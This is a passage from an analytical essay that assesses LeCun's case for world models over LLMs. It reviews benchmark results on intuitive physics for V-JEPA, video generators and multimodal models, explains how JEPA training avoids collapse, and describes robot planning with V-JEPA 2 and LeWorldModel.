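Zhu and colleagues take the last column as a sign that models bypass vision, but it reflects the questions at least as much, since a model could evidently answer most of them from the wording. The middle column is more informative. The two smallest models in the table followed the false text about half the time or more, but GPT-5.4 nearly always answered according to the video, which it could not have done without processing the video. The paper's conclusion that leading closed models frequently ignore what they see does not fit its own figures for GPT-5.4.

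The benchmark's harder tasks make it more difficult to guess from words. In one, the model watches the start of an event and picks the next frame from six options, so chance is 16.7 per cent. Several open models scored about that or lower, while GPT-5.4 scored 37.5 per cent and its successor GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 per cent. In the other task, the model puts shuffled frames in order. GPT-5.5 got 72 per cent right with three frames and 40.5 per cent with four, where chance is about 4 per cent. The best score with four frames was 46.5 per cent.

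The better models do extract some information about physical events from images, but they do worse as the sequence gets longer. When they chose the wrong next frame, they typically skipped ahead. Shown a hairdryer pointed at a piece of paper, a model chose the frame in which the paper had already blown away instead of the one in which it began to flutter. One might expect this mistake from a system that has learned how such events usually end, and it fits LeCun's diagnosis quite well. However, the models received only eight still frames from each video, which is a poor way to judge motion, and each of the harder tasks had only about 400 items. The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is also a reason to think these scores could still rise.

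### One spectrum

LeCun presents LLMs and world models as two different kinds of machine, but Dubois argues that an LLM is a special case of a world model. In this formal sense, a world model consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting point and a transition function T, which takes a state and an action and gives the probabilities of the next state. For an LLM, the state is the text so far, an action is the choice of one token, and T adds that token to the end of the text.

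The mathematics is right, but it settles very little. A typewriter is also a world model by this definition, with the page as the state, a keystroke as the action, and the page with one more letter as the next state. LeCun wants a machine to learn T, the function that determines the next state, because in the physical world T describes how cups fall and tables slide. In an LLM, T only adds the chosen token to the text, so it needs no learning. As Dubois acknowledges, everything the LLM has learned is in how it chooses the next token.

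The paper's other idea is more useful. It arranges existing methods in a line from next-token prediction to JEPA:

- **Next token:** the network predicts one token at a time.
- **Several tokens:** it predicts the next few at once, which improved results on a coding test by 15 per cent.
- **Summary:** it also predicts a compressed description of the text still to come.
- **Next internal state:** it predicts its own next representation.
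- **JEPA:** it predicts the representation of a future observation, given an action.

The first four can all train on ordinary text. LeCun's claim about what a network should learn from is therefore separate from his claim about what it should predict, although he usually makes them together. A network could predict representations and still train only on text, and LeCun told Fridman in 2022 that his approach could be applied to text. The infant evidence is relevant only to the first claim. A baby learning by watching a toy fall is a reason to train on video, but it doesn't show whether a machine should predict pixels, tokens or representations.

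Dubois places the real break at the last step, because JEPA needs recordings that show which action led to which result. The paper estimates that about 10⁹ such samples exist, against 10¹³ tokens of text. Gamble is more optimistic, arguing that a system can use video without action labels to learn how objects fall. Both may be right, since unlabelled video could teach a network what usually happens next, but a world model in LeCun's sense also needs some examples of actions and their results. Dubois agrees with LeCun that current LLMs cannot plan with such a model, and disagrees mainly about whether reaching that ability requires a fresh start.

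### Theorems, dishwashers and driverless cars

LeCun's argument also implies that physical tasks people take for granted should be hard for AI. In his 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that computers can easily do some complex, high-level tasks but cannot do everyday ones, such as grabbing an object. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. He said no machine could learn to drive in 20 hours like a teenager, or clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher like any ten-year-old.

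The range of tasks that are easy for machines, one side of the paradox, has since grown greatly. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and have proved major theorems. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle.

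LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and code. He told Gamble that language models work so well there because the manipulation of symbols is itself the "substrate of reasoning". He said they will never succeed at everyday common sense and planning. The distinction has some merit, since a proof is made of symbols and a computer can check it without any information about the physical world. Developers also train the leading models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so their success in mathematics does not come from text prediction alone.

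But the exception narrows his claim, and code is the hardest case for him to explain. He told Gamble that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Yet a programmer who changes a line has to anticipate what the program will do, which is the job LeCun gives to a world model. An AI agent can avoid some of this prediction by running the program and looking at the result, but it would be strange if a system that wrote most of a laboratory's code could predict nothing about how code behaves. The more defensible claim is that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of *physical* actions well enough.

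The order in which AI gained its abilities also fits poorly with LeCun's view. In 2022 he advised researchers not to worry about high-level human reasoning until they could reproduce what a cat does. He ranked the basic physics of the world as the first problem to solve, and whatever distinguishes human intelligence from that of other animals as "number 634". AI has since reached research mathematics without first matching a cat's grasp of the physical world. If physical common sense were the foundation of all higher reasoning, this should not have been possible. It may still be the foundation of everyday reasoning, and LeCun's premise about common sense strictly requires only that.

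Driverless cars are mixed evidence for LeCun's argument. In 2022 he said that even millions of hours of simulated practice had not taught a car to drive itself properly. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, the company found that they were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A teenager with 20 hours of practice would probably have known to wait behind the patrol cars. Waymo's cars also rely on cameras and other sensors, so their success doesn't show that a model can learn how the world works from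 text alone.

Evidence from household robots supports LeCun more clearly, at least on the speed of learning. Gamble reports that the robotics company Generalist trains its models on roughly 500,000 hours of physical interaction, recorded by devices that people wore while doing everyday tasks. That is about 30 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The makers of these robots accept that text will not teach a machine to load a dishwasher. But they have not found a way to teach it with as little experience as a child needs, and LeCun still has to show that his method can do better.

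## What models trained on video have learned about physics

LeCun thinks that training a network to predict missing pixels in video, much as an LLM predicts the next token, wastes effort on detail that nobody could predict. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, gives the example of a field in which the network would have to predict the position of every blade of grass. The path of a ball crossing the field is predictable, but it affects few of the pixels.

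Pixel prediction can also produce blurred pictures. Suppose a falling pencil is equally likely to land to the left or to the right. If a network must give one answer and is trained to minimise the squared error of each pixel, it does best by averaging the two outcomes, so it draws two faint pencils. An LLM avoids this by giving every possible token a probability, but there are too many possible video frames to list them all. Modern video generators mostly avoid the blur by starting from random noise and turning it into one of the possible futures, though the complaint about wasted effort could still apply to them.

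### How V-JEPA works

V-JEPA predicts representations instead of pixels. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe its training, which repeats these steps:

1. Cut a clip of up to three seconds into small patches and remove large blocks of them, hiding the same areas from the first frame to the last.
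2. Run the remaining patches through an encoder, a network that turns them into representations.
3. Run the complete clip through a second encoder, the target encoder, to get representations of the hidden patches.
4. Use a third network, the predictor, to estimate those representations from the first encoder's output.
5. Adjust the first encoder and the predictor to bring the estimate closer to the target.

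The quantity that training minimises, the loss, is

L = ‖ p(f(x)) − f̄(y) ‖₁

Here x is the visible part of the clip, y is the complete clip, f is the encoder, f̄ is the target encoder and p is the predictor. The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. V-JEPA computes this sum only over the hidden patches.

If nothing in the visible part helps predict the texture of a carpet, the encoder can reduce the loss by leaving the texture out of its representations. But it could reduce the loss further by leaving everything out. If both encoders gave the same list of numbers for every video, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero. Researchers call this failure "collapse".

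V-JEPA avoids collapse by updating the target encoder slowly. Training never adjusts the target encoder directly to make the targets easier. Instead, its weights θ̄ follow a moving average of the first encoder's weights θ:

θ̄ ← αθ̄ + (1 − α)θ

At the start of training α is 0.998, so the target encoder moves 0.2 per cent of the way towards the first encoder at each step. This works in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) notes that theorists have only a limited understanding of why, since the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

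LeWorldModel, another JEPA that LeCun worked on, has a single encoder and prevents collapse with a penalty called SIGReg:

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

In this formula, z is the representation of the next frame, ẑ is the prediction of it, Z is a batch of representations, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. SIGReg pushes the representations to spread out in a bell curve in every direction. It projects them onto 1,024 random lines and measures how far the values on each line depart from a bell curve. If the encoder has collapsed, all the values on each line sit at one point, so the penalty is large.

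### From prediction error to surprise

To give V-JEPA a version of the looking test used with infants, researchers hide the future instead of part of the picture. The predictor estimates the representations of the next M frames from the first C frames, and the target encoder then processes what actually happened. The distance between the two is the surprise at time t:

S_t = ‖ p(f(C frames from t)) − f̄(the M frames that follow) ‖₁

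The researchers measure V-JEPA's prediction error, or "surprise," at points along each video and average the results. Given a possible video and an impossible one, V-JEPA passes if the impossible video has the higher average. For example, if a ball rolls behind a screen and V-JEPA's representations preserve information about it, the error should rise when the ball doesn't come out the other side. But the differences are small. In one test of object permanence, average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, so it helps if the two videos match in everything else.

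Garrido and colleagues used three sets of videos: IntPhys, the simulated benchmark from Dupoux's group; GRASP, which is also simulated but covers more properties; and InfLevel, which uses real footage. Guessing would get 50 per cent of pairs right on each, while V-JEPA got 98 per cent on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts hidden patches as pixels, and the multimodal models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did little better than an untrained network.

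The researchers tested the multimodal models differently, because these models produce text and have no comparable surprise score. They showed each model both videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics. In 10 to 15 per cent of cases Gemini did not choose, for example answering that both were plausible, and the researchers marked this as wrong. A model could also fail because it compares two videos badly, regardless of what it has learned about physics. The comparison with VideoMAEv2 is fairer, because VideoMAEv2 was tested with the same surprise score. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out language models or pixel predictors learning intuitive physics.

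V-JEPA's results were uneven. A smaller version, trained only on tutorial videos, scored 98 per cent on support in GRASP, 75 per cent on gravity and 62 per cent on inertia, but it did not reliably beat untrained networks on solidity or collisions. It also failed on solidity and gravity in InfLevel, although those tests require remembering an earlier scene and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate may be too low to capture interactions between objects, that the training videos may contain too few interactions, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself.

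They infer from these results that intuitive physics does not require built-in core knowledge. This is reasonable for object permanence and continuity, because V-JEPA started from random numbers and nobody gave it the notion of an object. The results make LeCun's account of infants more plausible, but they can't show that infants learn the same way. Solidity is also part of the core knowledge that Spelke describes, and the infants in the drawbridge experiment seemed to expect it at five months. Learning solidity from video would have been the best evidence against her view, but V-JEPA did not learn it.

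The amount of video V-JEPA needed looks more encouraging for LeCun. When the researchers retrained it on just 128 hours of tutorials, less time than a two-month-old has been awake, it still scored above 70 per cent on every property in IntPhys. However, they kept total training at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the network went through each hour about 2,000 times.

### A harder test

Several of the same researchers then built a more difficult benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It uses photorealistic scenes in which objects go out of sight, sometimes because the camera moves. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where chance is 50 per cent. The last column is for 344 videos whose answers the researchers have not released.

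| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| Humans | not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA 2's lead over Gemini on the held-out videos amounts to one video. V-JEPA's fall from 98 to 54 per cent suggests that it had learned something much narrower than the principle that hidden objects still exist, which people can apply in unfamiliar settings. Part of the fall may be due to memory, since objects in IntPhys 2 stay hidden for longer.

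The first column also weakens the contrast that Garrido and colleagues drew between JEPAs and models that generate pictures. Cosmos, a video generator, came within two points of V-JEPA 2 on the original IntPhys. It predicts a compressed version of each frame, but the compression is designed for reconstructing the picture.

### Video from children's head cameras

V-JEPA's training videos come mostly from the internet and look little like what a baby sees. For *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. They concluded that visual data alone may not be enough to learn intuitive physics, and that information about the child's own movements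 might help.

This result doesn't count for much against LeCun, because the other models did almost as badly. In the same study, V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52 per cent, and the V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54 per cent. Because nearly every model failed the test, it can't show which videos teach the most. The training set was also small, roughly equal to the hours a two-month-old has been awake, and included nothing of what infants see in their first six months.

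In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) trained a small V-JEPA on BabyView, a collection of about 868 hours of head-camera video from children aged 6 to 36 months, and gave it easier tests. Its accuracy on the original IntPhys rose only from about 50 per cent to the mid-50s, and on Physical Concepts, another set of simulated videos, it ended near 50 per cent. That is a poor result for the infant analogy, but the model processed only about a hundredth as many clips in training as the one in the study by Garrido and colleagues.

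Xu and Cai mainly asked whether a model's surprise occurs in the right place. They marked the frames and patches where each violation was visible, and compared the surprise there with the average over the whole picture. At an early stage of training on BabyView, the two measures gave different results on 28.7 per cent of the Physical Concepts pairs. In 19 of the 150 pairs, the overall score was right even though the score at the violation was wrong. Xu and Cai suggest that one reason the local score can be wrong is that a moving ball may be harder to predict than the empty space left by a ball that has vanished, so the *possible* video produces more error.

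The 28.7 per cent is not a general error rate for V-JEPA. The two measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs both before training and at the end of it. When only the surprise at the violation counted, accuracy on continuity fell from about 80 per cent to 54 per cent for a V-JEPA trained on the footage Su and colleagues used, but rose from about 68 to 73 per cent for a much larger V-JEPA trained on internet video. A high overall score can therefore be misleading, but the larger model's success on continuity seems real.

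### Whether video generators fail

If LeCun is right about pixels, models that generate video should learn little physics. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (*The Invisible Hand of Physics*, 2026) looked for it inside three diffusion models, which generate a video by removing noise step by step. They ran each model backwards from an existing video towards noise, recorded its activations, and trained linear probes on them to distinguish possible events from impossible ones. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, probes of the best generator were right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for a version of V-JEPA 2. On IntPhys 2, all the models scored between about 55 and 68 per cent, and none was clearly best. Probes of the compressed video that the generators take as input did no better than chance, so the generators must have computed the relevant information themselves.

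Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, got less favourable results for diffusion. On IntPhys 2, they counted a scene as correct only if the probe rated both physically possible videos above both impossible ones, which a random ordering does one time in six. With their most powerful probe, the diffusion model LTX-Video scored 48 per cent, V-JEPA 2 scored 66 per cent and the newer V-JEPA 2.1 scored 59 per cent. VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing pixels, scored highest at 74 per cent. On a second benchmark, V-JEPA scored highest at 95 per cent, compared with 92 for VideoMAE and 83 for LTX-Video.

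These probes learned from labelled examples of impossible events, so their scores aren't comparable with V-JEPA's surprise scores. The probes also show only that a model contains information that separates possible from impossible events, which it may not use. Even so, their results are strong evidence against the idea that a network has to predict representations to learn any intuitive physics.

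Using the information to predict what happens next seems to be much harder for video generators. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 generators on pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box on the edge of a table just short of its tipping point and the same box just past it. A generator solved a pair only if it produced the right outcome for both pictures, so guessing would solve 25 per cent. The best generator, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3 per cent, and none solved more than 5.3 per cent of the simulated pairs. They did worse than chance because they usually showed the same outcome for both pictures, which guarantees one mistake.

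The best generator solved 73.7 per cent of pairs when the prompt stated the correct outcome, so it could depict most of the correct outcomes but could not predict them.

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a multimodal model, did far better than the video generators. Luo and colleagues moved objects in equal steps, only one of which changed the outcome. The model changed its answer on 61 per cent of the steps that changed the outcome and 15 per cent of those that didn't. For every video generator, the two rates were within seven percentage points of each other. A more capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, solved 87.3 per cent of the realistic pairs, although it was often wrong very close to the point where the outcome changed.

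LeCun could cite the generators' failure as support, but the model that succeeded is the kind he criticises. It may have relied on something it learned from text, such as the rule that a box tips once its centre of mass passes the edge. The study didn't test a JEPA, so it isn't evidence that predicting representations would have worked better. A JEPA doesn't produce a video or a sentence, so the researchers would have needed another way to read its prediction.

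### Planning with a JEPA

V-JEPA predicts what it would observe next without taking actions into account, so it has at most an internal model. Assran and colleagues turned its successor, V-JEPA 2, into a world model in LeCun's sense. They first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. Then they froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of how the arm and gripper moved. The new predictor takes the current representation and a movement, and predicts the next representation.

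To use it, the researchers give the robot a picture of the goal. A search procedure tries out many sequences of movements in the predictor and looks for the one that minimises

E(a) = ‖ P(a, s, z) − z_goal ‖₁

where a is the sequence of movements, s is the position of the arm and gripper, z is the representation of the current camera image, P gives the predicted final representation, and z_goal is the representation of the goal picture. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new image and plans again.

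In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the robot arm moved to within 4 centimetres of its target in all three reaching tests that Assran and colleagues describe. It could also grasp objects and move them without training for those tasks. But for picking and placing, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, first the object in the gripper and then the object near its destination, so the system did not have to work out that it should pick the object up first.

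This is the best evidence for LeCun's proposal that a machine should learn mostly by watching, then learn from a little action. It is weaker evidence for the comparison with babies, since a million hours of video is more than 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake.

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and can train on one graphics processor in a few hours. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks. On Push-T, which involves pushing a block into a target position, its success rate was 18 per cent higher than that of PLDM, an earlier JEPA that also learned directly from pixels. On Push-T and on moving a jointed arm, it beat DINO-WM, which uses an image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images. DINO-WM did slightly better at manipulating a cube in three dimensions, and both other models did better on the simplest task, moving between two rooms.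 Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg works badly on that task because it forces very simple data to spread out over too many dimensions.

LeWorldModel's prediction error rose significantly when an object jumped to a random place, but not when an object changed colour. The model had learned from recordings of the same simulated environments, so this is weak evidence that it has learned physics in general. It also needs a record of the action at every step, and it can plan only a short way ahead because its errors accumulate as each prediction becomes the input for the next. Maes and colleagues propose training first on large and varied video collections, so that each new task needs less data.
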